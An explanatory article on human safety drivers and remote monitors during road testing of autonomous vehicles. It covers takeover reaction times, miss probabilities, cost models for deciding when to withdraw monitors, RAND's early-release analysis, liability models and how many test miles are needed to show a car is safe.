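# Human monitors during the vetting of autonomous systems: how long to keep them and whether they prevent accidents

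## What a human monitor does while an autonomous system is being vetted

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and carries out a task, such as driving a car, without a person working the controls. Early versions make mistakes, and developers find some of them only on real roads. Developers therefore pay a person, the human monitor, to watch the machine and step in when it errs. A monitor who sits in the driving seat with full controls is a safety driver. The supervised period is the time or mileage during which every vehicle in operation has a monitor. It ends with withdrawal, the decision to run without a monitor on board.

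SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) describes how the levels differ. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving but can ask a person to take over. At Level 4 the system must also bring the vehicle to a safe stop without help while it is within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its developers designed it for. For example, the trucks in Cosmin-Spanoche's model fleet drive themselves only on mapped highways and ramps, in nothing worse than light rain. Level 5 has no such limits.

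A paid monitor in a prototype works under different conditions from a customer supervising driver assistance, though the two look much alike from outside. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers test drivers of Level 3 to 5 prototypes but not Levels 1 and 2. For Level 4 and 5 tests, the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019) recommends that employers check driving records, screen for drugs, train monitors on a closed course, ban personal phones and record whether the monitor is watching the road. Its baseline for rest is 15 minutes in every two hours. No employer imposes such rules on customers like the 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Applying results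 about one group to the other therefore requires care.

### One test drive, from failure to outcome

Suppose a Level 4 prototype is driving down a city street at 30 miles an hour with a safety driver behind the wheel. A pedestrian steps off the curb, but the software classifies the pedestrian as harmless clutter and the car holds its speed. This is an autonomy failure, an error that would lead to a crash or other harm if nobody intervened. The safety driver's response can be divided into taking in information, deciding and acting, the steps Cosmin-Spanoche uses to model tasks in truck fleets.

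The monitor has to notice when the car fails to brake as it should. No alarm sounds, because software that has misread a pedestrian does not detect a problem. DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* describes takeovers without warning as apparently the vast majority in real traffic, although most research concerns takeovers with a warning. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not prevent the car from leaving its lane. People can miss warnings too. In the simulator study behind Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, half the participants reported not seeing the visual warning. People also become worse at detecting rare events during a long, uneventful watch, a decline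 called the vigilance decrement.

Next the monitor must judge whether the car will handle the situation by itself. A prototype that brakes later than a person would looks at first exactly like one that won't brake at all. Waiting to find out leaves less distance to stop, but braking hard unnecessarily risks a collision from behind. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China, and 21 of them preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the machine's decision might be the right one. The drivers relied on their experience of what the car could handle, and each software update made part of that experience out of date. One driver said that engineers gave only a rough idea of what a new version would do.

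*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit et al., 2016) found that test drivers in the California trials took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a disengagement, which is a switch from automated to human control made by the monitor or requested by the system. Timing began at the disengagement, so the figure excludes the time a monitor needs to detect an error that triggers no warning. Participants in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) needed 2.63 seconds to perceive and react when they expected a takeover, and the paper calculates 3.55 seconds for an unexpected one. DEKRA gives a range of 2.8 to about 40 seconds, depending on the task, the warning and what counts as a safe takeover.

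A quick response can also be wrong. In the Mineta study, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking after they took over, and a third of those believed afterwards that they had braked. A monitor usually gets no help from the automation after taking over. For 23 of the 26 drivers in China, touching the controls shut it off.

Whether the monitor prevents a collision can depend on fractions of a second. At 30 miles an hour the car covers 44 feet a second, so it reaches a pedestrian 88 feet ahead in two seconds. If hard braking on a dry road stops the car in about 43 feet, the monitor has roughly one second to notice, decide and press the pedal. If the monitor does this in 0.83 seconds, the car stops eight or nine feet short. If it takes 1.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 miles an hour, and if it takes 2.63 seconds, the monitor reaches the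 brake after the impact. FAAC's *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation* describes a simulator test in which driver assistance steered into oncoming traffic, leaving 2.2 seconds to avoid a crash, and 53% of the assisted drivers crashed. The account comes from FAAC itself, which sells simulators, but the result is at least consistent with the arithmetic.

A monitor's takeover may prevent harm, reduce it, come too late, or occasionally cause a crash that the car would have avoided. The drive log does not always show which of these happened. When it doesn't, developers can run a counterfactual simulation, which replays the drive to estimate what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened.

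### The failure rate and the miss probability

Two quantities summarize the drive. The rate of autonomy failures per mile is λ (lambda). The chance that the monitor fails to prevent the harm once a failure occurs is the miss probability, p. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat car and monitor as one combined system, whose failures include the product of the two:

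rate of harm that gets past the monitor = λ × p

If a car fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles and its monitor misses one failure in 50, the car will cause harm once in 500,000 miles. Brad Templeton's 2018 essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives roughly that rate for police-reported accidents with ordinary human drivers.

If the software then improves tenfold, to one failure in 100,000 miles, but the monitor has less to do and starts missing one failure in five, harm still gets through once in 500,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but Koopman and Osyk warn that supervision becomes harder as the machine matures. Their case for safe testing therefore requires both an alert monitor who responds in time and handles the failure properly, and failures of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise.

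The product omits crashes that monitors cause and crashes in which the software was not at fault. Also, p is an average over the failures the car still has. If engineers fix the slow, obvious errors first, the remaining ones may leave less time to react, and p can rise even if the monitor is just as attentive as before.

Disengagements are a poor substitute for λ. People initiated on average 86% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Some did so as a precaution when the car may have been handling the situation. A failure that the monitor doesn't notice may also produce no disengagement. California's legal definition, as AVSC reproduced it in 2019, covers detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, but in everyday use "disengagement"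 can mean any switch-off, including the end of a test, so AVSC avoids the term.

### Where the monitor sits

Not every monitor has a steering wheel. The position determines what a person can still do when a crash is two seconds away.

| Position | Means of intervening | In the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Driving seat | Steering, brake and accelerator | Can brake or swerve, if the whole response takes about a second |
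| Passenger seat with a stop button | A command to stop | Can start a stop, but cannot steer or accelerate out of the way |
| Second operator beside a safety driver | Spoken warnings | Can shout, but the driver must still hear, look and act |
| Following car | Radio, perhaps with a remote stop switch | Often cannot see what the test car is approaching; can at best trigger a stop |
| Remote desk | Messages and advice; in some services, driving controls | Sees the scene after a transmission delay, and may be watching other vehicles |

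A second operator adds a salary to the cost of testing and is useful mainly before the last two seconds. In Cosmin-Spanoche's truck fleet, this person watches a display for objects the system has missed and unsuitable plans, and warns the safety driver early. AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing so that the driver can concentrate on safety. Templeton adds that a colleague makes the work less boring and can watch the road while the driver glances away for a moment.

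In remote supervision, staff outside the vehicle oversee it and advise it or, in some services, drive it. The operations center in Cosmin-Spanoche's model follows several trucks at once and can alert the driver or call the emergency services, but it has no direct control. A car moving at 44 feet a second travels more than four feet during each tenth of a second of delay. A remote monitor can therefore help far more readily when a car has stopped because its system can't determine how to proceed, or when the trouble is visible well ahead, than when the car is about to hit someone. SAE International judged in 2020 that too little was known about remote test driving to give even preliminary guidance.

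### Protection, evidence and data

The monitor is there to protect the public. The supervised period must also produce evidence about whether the system is safe enough to run alone, and it supplies data from which the system learns. AVSC treats safety as the test driver's sole responsibility, but the employers described to Chu and colleagues wanted both safety and reliable takeover data, and they resolved the tension in opposite ways. One company asked its driver to take over less readily, because an immediate takeover hides how the car would have reacted. Another driver's manager insisted on prompt takeovers and no probing of the car's limits. A third driver admitted to occasionally letting odd behavior continue on an empty road out of curiosity.

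Early takeovers protect people, but they also prevent anyone from seeing whether the car would have recovered. The monitors had an incentive to take over early, because accident rate was the most important measure of their performance, and eight of the 26 monitors said that an accident would bring punishment or even dismissal. A more basic problem is that a very good monitor can make a poor system look ready. A clean crash record with monitors on board is evidence about λ × p, the accident rate with monitors, but withdrawing them exposes the public to λ, the rate without them.

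Too much human intervention also hampers learning. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) presents a method for training driving software with a human mentor who takes over when necessary. If takeovers are unlimited, the software can come to depend on them and fail when it drives alone. The method therefore applies a small penalty at the first step of each takeover, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the software's action and the human's. The penalty is zero when the two actions point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

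### The comparison with a learner driver

Defenders of road testing often point out that society already lets incompetent drivers practice in traffic. Templeton compares robot cars to teenagers, who start in a parking lot, soon learn all they can there, and move to real roads beside an instructor who may have a second brake pedal. Robot cars likewise outgrow the test track. In both cases the public accepts some risk now for better driving later. The argument is stronger for robot cars in one respect, because what one car learns can be shared with the whole fleet.

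The comparison with a learner driver is weaker when applied to the supervisor. A learner makes mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert, and any experienced driver can foresee them. A mature prototype may go thousands of miles between errors, and its next error may be one no human driver would make. Templeton also concedes that developers have billions to spend and can afford safer alternatives if any exist, while a family teaching a teenager cannot. Sharing lessons between cars also carries a risk, because a flaw in an update can reach every car at once, while a learner's bad habit stays with the learner.

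### Three choices

At any time the operator can keep the system off the road, run it with monitors or run it without them. Off the road, the system harms nobody in traffic, and developers can still use simulation, closed tracks and shadow driving, in which a person drives a sensor-equipped car and engineers later compare the software's decisions with the human's. Templeton regards shadow driving as very limited because the recording can't show what would have happened after the software steered differently from the driver. If the operator runs the system with monitors, it pays wages for every mile, and autonomy failures cause harm at the rate λ × p. Removing the monitors ends the wages, and the rate becomes λ. Which option costs least depends on the wages, the cost of a crash, λ and p.

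An operator need not keep or withdraw monitors everywhere at once. It might withdraw them on quiet streets in daylight, keep them on highways, and suspend driving in snow. It can also put monitors back after a bad software update.

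## Cost models of when to withdraw the monitor

The simplest model of withdrawal compares the cost of a mile with a monitor on board to the cost of a mile without one. Let w be the cost of the monitor per mile, and C the average cost of the crash that follows when nobody prevents the harm. With a monitor, each mile costs w in wages plus λpC in crashes. Without one, it costs λC. The monitor therefore prevents crashes worth λ(1−p)C per mile, and withdrawal pays once this saving is smaller than the wage:

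λ < w / ((1−p)C)

Suppose a monitor costs $2 a mile and misses one failure in five, and the average crash costs $100,000. Withdrawing the monitor saves money once the car fails less than once in 40,000 miles. At exactly that rate, crashes cost $2.50 a mile without a monitor, and the total with a monitor is the same, $2 in wages and 50 cents in crashes. If the average crash costs $1 million instead, the operator should keep the monitor until the car fails less than once in 400,000 miles.

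### Choosing values for w and C

The lower crash cost is close to a U.S. average. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) start from a U.S. government estimate that crashes cost $836 billion in 2010. They divide by 24 million damaged vehicles and adjust for inflation, which gives about $39,000 per vehicle in 2017, or $78,000 for a two-car collision. But that average includes many minor crashes. If engineers have already fixed the errors that cause minor crashes and the remaining errors involve pedestrians or highway speeds, C could be many times higher. An operator needs the average cost of the crashes its system could still cause in the places where it drives.

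Monitors earn hourly wages, so their cost per mile falls as speed rises. At $40 an hour, a monitor costs $2 a mile in city traffic averaging 20 miles an hour and 67 cents a mile on a highway at 60. With a $1 million crash and the same miss probability, the highway threshold is one failure in 1.2 million miles, three times as strict as the city threshold. Crashes at highway speed also tend to be worse, which makes the highway threshold even stricter.

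Cars also rarely lose all human help when the monitor is withdrawn. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) expects remote staff to remain part of robotaxi operations through this decade and probably the next. If remote staff would prevent some of the harm anyway, the on-board monitor should be credited only with preventing harm that they would not. If q is the chance that remote staff fail to prevent the harm from a failure, the on-board monitor saves λ(q−p)C per mile. If remote staff catch 30% of failures, q is 0.7, and with wages of $2 per mile and a $1 million crash, the withdrawal threshold moves from one failure in 400,000 miles to one in 250,000. For failures that leave only two seconds to react, however, q is close to 1 and remote staff hardly change the result.

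Remote staff are cheaper when several cars share one person. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to study how many remote supervisors autonomous cars need when merging into traffic that includes human drivers. When the autonomous cars cooperate, supervision becomes more reliable by orders of magnitude, and the number of supervisors needed per car falls as more autonomous cars join the road. These are mathematical bounds for one maneuver, so they don't establish that a remote supervisor could handle every failure on a city street, but they suggest why an operator might keep remote staff long after removing the safety driver. A supervisor shared by ten cars at 20 cents a mile, who catches only 30% of failures, is worth the money until the car fails less than once in 1.5 million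 miles.

### Whose costs count

An operator pays all of a monitor's wages but often only part of the cost of a crash. Injured people, their families, insurers and public hospitals can bear the rest. If the operator pays a quarter of a $1 million crash, it saves money by withdrawing the monitor once failures fall to one in 100,000 miles. Counting everyone's losses, it should wait until they fall to one in 400,000. Between those two rates, withdrawing the monitor saves the operator money but increases the total cost to everyone. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman told a U.S. House committee that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at the expense of other road users.

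The operator's losses can also be larger than the victims'. Koopman warns in his essay on remote drivers that a company might become profitable by reducing human involvement, but might go out of business after a high-profile crash if it goes too far. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and one crash in 20 would destroy it. Each crash then costs the owners $50 million on average, and they should keep monitors until the car fails less than once in about 20 million miles, even if they consider only their own losses. A start-up with a few months of cash left faces different incentives, because it cannot lose more than it has and must pay wages this month.

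A regulator therefore can't assume that an operator, by its own calculation, will withdraw the monitor too early or too late. The timing depends on how much of the harm the operator has to pay for and how much it stands to lose.

### When the right choice is to stop operating

Under the withdrawal rule, the worse the monitors are, the sooner it pays to withdraw them. If monitors' wages are $2 per mile and a crash costs $1 million, an operator whose monitors miss 20% of failures should keep them until the car fails less than once in 400,000 miles. An operator whose monitors miss 90% could withdraw them at one failure in 50,000 miles. The earlier withdrawal saves money because these monitors prevent few crashes, not because the car is safer on its own.

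The rule compares two ways of driving but leaves out the option of not driving. To include that option, we need the value of a mile, meaning what the trip and its data are worth to the people whose costs count. Driving makes sense only if the cheaper way costs less per mile than this value. The table uses an invented value of $5 a mile.

| Miles between failures | Cost per mile without a monitor | With an attentive monitor (p = 0.2) | With an inattentive monitor (p = 0.9) | Best choice |
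|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $20.00 | $6.00 | $20.00 | Stop |
| 100,000 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $11.00 | Keep an attentive monitor; stop if none is available |
| 250,000 | $4.00 | $2.80 | $5.60 | Keep an attentive monitor; otherwise run without |
| 500,000 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $3.80 | Run without a monitor |

The car that fails once in 100,000 miles costs $10 a mile to run without a monitor, and each mile is worth only $5. Under the simple rule, the operator would still remove an inattentive monitor, because doing so saves $1 a mile. The operator should instead take the car off the road or find a way to make its monitors attentive. With attentive monitors, each mile costs $4 and testing can continue. An operator that wants to remove monitors because they miss too much must therefore also show that the system is good enough to run alone.

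### How long the system takes to improve

The rule gives a failure rate, but an operator planning a budget needs a mileage. That depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as the fleet gains experience. A simple learning curve assumes that each doubling of total mileage cuts the failure rate by the same percentage:

λ(M) = λ₀ × (M₀/M)^a

Here M is the fleet's total mileage, λ₀ is the failure rate at an earlier mileage M₀, and the exponent a measures the speed of learning. If withdrawal requires a rate of λ*, the supervised period ends at

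M* = M₀ × (λ₀/λ*)^(1/a)

Suppose a fleet has driven 100,000 miles and its cars fail once every 1,000 miles. To reach one failure every 40,000 miles, the failure rate must fall 40-fold. If the rate is inversely proportional to mileage (a = 1), the fleet reaches that target at 4 million miles. If the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of mileage (a = ½), the fleet needs 1,600 times its current mileage, or 160 million miles.

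The exponent also determines what the supervised period costs. At $2 a mile, wages come to about $8 million on the fast curve and $320 million on the slow one. The system fails about 370 times on the fast curve and 7,800 times on the slow one. If monitors miss one in five failures, roughly 74 crashes result on the fast curve and 1,560 on the slow one. If the average crash costs $1 million and the failure rate must fall 400-fold, supervision ends after 40 million miles on the fast curve and 16 billion on the slow one. No test fleet will drive 16 billion supervised miles, so an operator on the slow curve has to learn in some other way, such as through simulation or by limiting the system to easier roads.

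Disengagement records can make a system seem to improve faster than it does. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts that trends in disengagements are useful for planning road tests, but warns that better machine learning most likely makes drivers less able to take over when they need to. Suppose failures fall from one in 1,000 miles to one in 2,000, while the share that monitors notice falls from 80% to 40%. The logged failure rate then falls by a factor of four, from one in 1,250 miles to one in 5,000, although the actual rate has only halved. An operator who extrapolates from the logged rate will withdraw its monitors too early.

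### Whether the system learns more with a monitor present

If the system learns as much from a mile with a monitor as from a mile without one, learning has no effect on the withdrawal rule. It makes driving more worthwhile relative to leaving the cars parked, but by the same amount with or without a monitor. The rule changes only if the system learns more from one kind of mile. Suppose a monitored mile yields extra learning worth 50 cents. The monitor then effectively costs $1.50 a mile instead of $2, and with a $1 million crash the threshold tightens from one failure in 400,000 miles to one in about 530,000. If an unmonitored mile yields the extra 50 cents of learning instead, the threshold loosens to one in 320,000.

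A mile driven with a monitor is likely to be more useful for improving the system than one driven without. Each takeover marks a moment worth studying, and the monitor's steering and braking provide an example of what the car should have done. The monitor can also report that the car seemed to hesitate at a junction, even if nothing went wrong. When a takeover prevents a crash, the car remains available for further driving.

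A takeover prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done next, and software can come to depend on human help. *HAIM-DRL* penalizes each takeover and also estimates the total takeover cost likely to follow from each action. The software can therefore learn to avoid both the final mistake and the situations that lead to a takeover, such as approaching a merge too fast. This suggests that a monitor's effect on learning depends heavily on how engineers use the takeovers.

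Suppose a car costs $1 a mile to run and a monitor adds $2. Before crash costs, the same budget buys three times as many miles without monitors. If the failure rate falls in proportion to mileage, the unmonitored fleet reaches any given failure rate in about a third of the time. This is the most persuasive learning-based argument for withdrawing monitors early, but it applies only while crash costs stay low. At one failure in 10,000 miles and $1 million a crash, each unmonitored mile adds $100 in crash costs, far more than the $2 saved on the monitor.

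### Monitors who get worse as the system gets better

So far p has been fixed, but in Koopman and Osyk's model it rises as autonomy failures become rarer. They describe five regions of supervision, from a system that barely works to one that almost never fails.

| How often the system fails dangerously | State of the monitor | Consequence for road testing |
|---|---|---|
| Every few seconds | Constantly correcting the car | The system does not belong on public roads |
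| Often enough that another failure is likely within seconds or minutes | Alert, but may respond badly or grow tired | Safety depends on the monitor's skill and on rest |
| Infrequently | Likely to lose focus | The most dangerous region |
| Very infrequently, and the system detects most failures itself | Relatively disengaged | Acceptable if warnings come early enough for the monitor to re-engage |
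| Essentially never | Present in case the developers are wrong | Nobody can easily tell how well the monitor would perform |

The middle of this range can be worse than the beginning. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 miles and its monitor misses one failure in 100. The car crashes once in 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it fails once in 10,000 miles, but the monitor, with less to do, now misses one failure in five. The car now crashes once in 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement. That rate is also ten times the one Templeton gives for police-reported accidents with human drivers.

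Crashes become rarer only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the miss probability, p, rises. In the example, the failure rate fell by a factor of 10 while p rose by a factor of 20. But p can't exceed 1, so it can't keep rising by a larger factor than the failure rate falls for long. If the car improves to one failure in 100,000 miles and the monitor misses half of them, there is one crash in 200,000 miles. At one failure in a million miles, a monitor who misses 80% of them leaves one crash in 1.25 million miles.

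Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical. They draw one version in which supervision holds up well and another in which it fails badly enough to make the test car more dangerous than an ordinary car. Measured values of p are needed to tell which version is closer to the truth. Still, it is plausible that supervision gets worse as failures become rarer. At 30 miles an hour, one failure in 1,000 miles is about one every 33 hours of driving, or roughly one per working week. One in 10,000 miles is about one every two months of full-time driving. It would be surprising if a person watched the road equally well in both cases.

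### Supervision when p changes

If p, the share of failures that monitors miss, rises over time, an operator can't use a value measured early in the program to plan withdrawal. Suppose early tests show monitors missing one failure in 100. With wages of $2 per mile and a $1 million crash, the operator plans to withdraw them when the car fails once in 495,000 miles. If monitors are missing 60% of failures by the time the car approaches that rate, the correct threshold is one in 200,000. The operator will then keep paying monitors after they cost more than the harm they prevent. More seriously, it may have believed for years that they were still catching 99% of failures.

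Koopman and Osyk's model implies that operators would need to train monitors more often and check their attention more strictly as a car moves from frequent to infrequent failures. Many operators would naturally relax supervision at that stage, since the monitor seems to have less to do. The need for more training and stricter checks declines only when the car by itself is nearly as safe as a human driver.

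In the cost model, any measure that lowers p is worth spending up to λC multiplied by the reduction. At one failure in 10,000 miles and $1 million a crash, λC is $100 a mile. A second monitor who costs $2 a mile and lowers p from 0.2 to 0.1 then saves $10 a mile, which is well above the cost. At one failure in 400,000 miles, the same improvement saves 25 cents a mile and the second monitor isn't worth paying. An operator might reasonably add a second person halfway through the supervised period and go back to one later.

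Once a system seems almost never to fail, the monitor is useful mainly in case that estimate is wrong. Developers might think it 90% likely that their car fails only once in a million miles, and 10% likely that they have overlooked something and it fails once in 10,000. The weighted average is about one failure in 92,000 miles, and the higher rate accounts for nearly all of it. If the threshold for withdrawing the monitor is one failure in 400,000 miles, they should keep the monitor even though they are probably right about the car. How many miles they would need to rule out the higher rate is a statistical question outside the cost model.

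### RAND's model of waiting for safer cars

Keeping monitors can also do harm if supervision delays a technology that would save lives. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for estimating road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Users enter assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how quickly people will adopt automated cars, how safe those cars will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates the deaths each year, but it does not predict how fast the technology will improve.

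The two researchers used this model for a report, *The Enemy of Good*, which compares three policies. One allows consumer use when automated cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The others wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. As Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) puts the number of scenarios at 500 and describes two in detail:

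| | Release at 10% safer | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At release |
| Automated cars drive 80% of U.S. miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. More of it comes from earlier adoption than from faster learning. The cars that go on sale early have been replacing human drivers for 20 years by 2040, when the late cars first appear. They become nearly perfect only about five years before the late cars do.

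The assumptions about how cars learn matter more to whether the comparison is realistic. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting could come close to early release if cars improved quickly without widespread use, but it judges such improvement implausible. According to RAND's article, quick improvement was implausible because developers had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so miles accumulated slowly. Monitors appear only in that explanation, not as an input to the model. The model compares selling cars to consumers with not selling them, and doesn't consider a large fleet with monitors on board or a small one without.

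RAND's results are therefore of little direct use in deciding when to withdraw a monitor. They support putting many cars on the road, but they support removing monitors only if operators can't deploy that many because they can't afford or hire enough monitors. Half a million future lives don't depend on whether a robotaxi company keeps safety drivers in 100 cars in one city when it could easily pay them.

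The results also assume that it is possible to tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. RAND's article acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do this. It also discloses that Kalra's husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. The report went through peer review, and readers can test its assumptions in the published model.

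### Pilots and liability

*Optimal Automated Vehicle Piloting* (Dhaness, 2025), a master's thesis in civil engineering, presents three models of pilot programs, which are closer to the supervised period than consumer sales are. The models are for a planner who wants to maximize social welfare. A pilot that starts early has more failures, but the technology improves as a result and spreads sooner, a trade-off similar to the one in the learning curve above. The planner can adjust the inputs to suit a particular community, and a case study shows how. The abstract covers safety, adoption and learning but doesn't mention a human monitor, although disengagement rates are among the keywords.

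Dawid and Muehlheusser model when a company would choose to launch a self-driving car under different liability rules. A single firm invests in safety each year and sells the car once it is safe enough for some customers to want it. Unlike in RAND's account, delaying the launch doesn't deprive the car of experience it needs to become safer, because safety comes from investment rather than miles driven. The model has no monitor. They calibrate it to the U.S. car market, where conventional cars have 7.4 accidents per 100 cars a year.

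If the firm bears none of the additional liability, it launches early with a car that has 12 accidents per 100 cars a year, about 60% more than a conventional car. If it must pay a larger share of the damage, it launches later with a safer car, and the car eventually becomes safer still. But sales also start later and grow more slowly, so the firm has less reason to invest in the early years. The firm with no additional liability has the safest technology for the first eight years, and the firm with the highest liability share takes 20 years to move ahead. Above a share of 29%, the firm never develops the car.

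Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on the cost of investing in safety, and they chose values that would put the cutoff somewhere between zero and full liability, so the 29% is not an estimate of a real limit. The mechanism is more informative than the number. In the simple withdrawal rule, making the operator pay more of the crash cost keeps the monitor on board longer and has no disadvantage. In their model, however, a company that expects large liability costs may invest less in safety at first, and λ then falls more slowly.

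A negligence rule avoids much of this problem. The firm pays for all accidents until its car meets a safety standard and for none afterwards, so it hurries to reach the standard. A legal minimum for launch works in nearly the same way. In the calibration, the best standard is about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars a year, 15% more than for conventional cars. This rate is optimal in the model because early buyers value the car highly and because the car will improve, though other road users might reasonably object to the added risk.

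### Objections to counting future lives

The benefits of early release may never arrive. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that they would materialize only if companies could make the vehicles safe and reliable at scale, which might take five years or 25. A crash caused by removing a monitor today is a definite loss, whereas the lives that removal is supposed to help save depend on the technology, the market and the company all succeeding. A planner could account for this uncertainty by multiplying the future lives saved by the chance of success, but developers know most about that chance and have an interest in overstating it.

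It is also unclear which human driver the car should be safer than. Koopman (2024) notes in a set of slides that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old, and that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between U.S. states. About 28% of deaths involve alcohol or other impairment. The average American car is about 12 years old and often lacks the safety features of a new one. A robotaxi 10% safer than the national average could therefore be more dangerous than the driver it replaces, who in some places would be a sober adult in a new car.

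Total deaths can fall while some people face greater danger. Suppose an area has 80 deaths a year among people in cars and 20 among pedestrians. Automated cars reduce deaths in cars to 60 but raise pedestrian deaths to 30. Total deaths fall by 10%, enough for early release in RAND's comparison, but pedestrians are 50% more likely to die and gain nothing in return. Koopman proposes avoiding an increase in any group's risk and making an extra effort to reduce the risk to vulnerable groups. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* takes a similar position and notes that the Law Commission, a British law reform body, recommended in 2022 that regulators avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. A cost model that follows this approach would calculate λ and C separately for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, without letting one group's gain cancel another's loss.

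Defenders of early release can answer that waiting also transfers risk. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and someone killed by a drunk driver because a safer car was not available counts as much as a pedestrian killed in a test city. This argument is strong when the automated car is already safer for everyone who encounters it, but much weaker when the car still needs a monitor, because removing the monitor then leaves the people at risk today worse off than they would be under either human driving or proper supervision.

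Even someone who cares only about total lives saved has a reason for caution. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She thought vehicles should probably be released when their safety is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, argue that every publicized incident reduces confidence, so they would base deployment on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback from operations and an open safety culture. Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, object to the industry's view that a lower collision rate is the only measure that matters.

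RAND's two scenarios allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify delay. Early release saves 1.1 million lives and late release 580,000. If a backlash would end the technology permanently and waiting carried no such risk, the probability of a backlash under early release would have to reach about 47% for waiting 20 years to be the better choice. Nobody proposes to keep safety drivers that long on the chance of a backlash, so a one-year delay is a more useful case. Spread evenly over 20 years, the difference of 520,000 lives is 26,000 for each year of delay. An extra year of monitoring that delayed everything by a full year would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent backlash by 2.4 percentage points. A full year's delay is a pessimistic assumption, since the cars would still be driving and learning.

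## Statistical models of how much supervised operation is enough

An operator can use a cost model to find the failure rate at which removing the human monitor becomes worthwhile, but it still has to find out whether its car has reached that rate. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles this takes if road testing is the only evidence. Much of the later work responds to that paper.

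Suppose a car has some kind of harmful event, such as a fatal crash, at a constant rate r per mile, and what happens in one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To rule out the rate r with confidence c, the operator drives until a car that bad would have only a 1 − c chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − c gives

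n = −ln(1 − c) / r

To show with 95% confidence that events are at least a given distance apart on average, a fleet must drive about three times that distance without one, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) repeats RAND's best-known example, which uses the 2013 U.S. death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving eight hours a day at 20 miles an hour, would need 47 years to cover that distance, and at $2 a mile its monitors would earn $550 million.

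That requirement assumes that nobody dies. If some deaths occur, RAND's method requires 4.97 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below the human rate. A car that met this target exactly would have about 43 fatal crashes over that distance.

Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. If a crash costs $1 million and a monitor costs $2 a mile and misses one failure in five, the monitor can be withdrawn once the autonomy fails less than once in 400,000 miles. Showing that it does takes 1.2 million failure-free miles, which the same 100 cars could drive in 75 days. An operator can therefore test its cars' failure rate directly before withdrawing monitors, but not their death rate. It also can't infer the death rate from the failure rate, because a car that rarely fails may fail in unusually deadly ways.

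### What a clean supervised record measures

A clean supervised record limits only λ × p, the rate of dangerous failures times the share that monitors miss. To put an upper limit on λ, an operator also needs a lower limit on p. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million supervised miles without a death, and its monitors miss one dangerous failure in 50. Without monitors, the cars could still have a potentially fatal failure every 1.8 million miles, which is 50 times the human death rate.

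The table gives the clean mileage an operator needs for 95% confidence that its car alone would fail less than once in 400,000 miles.

| What the operator counts | Miles with none |
|---|---|
| Every autonomy failure, whether or not the monitor caught it | 1.2 million |
| Crashes only, with monitors who miss half of failures | 2.4 million |
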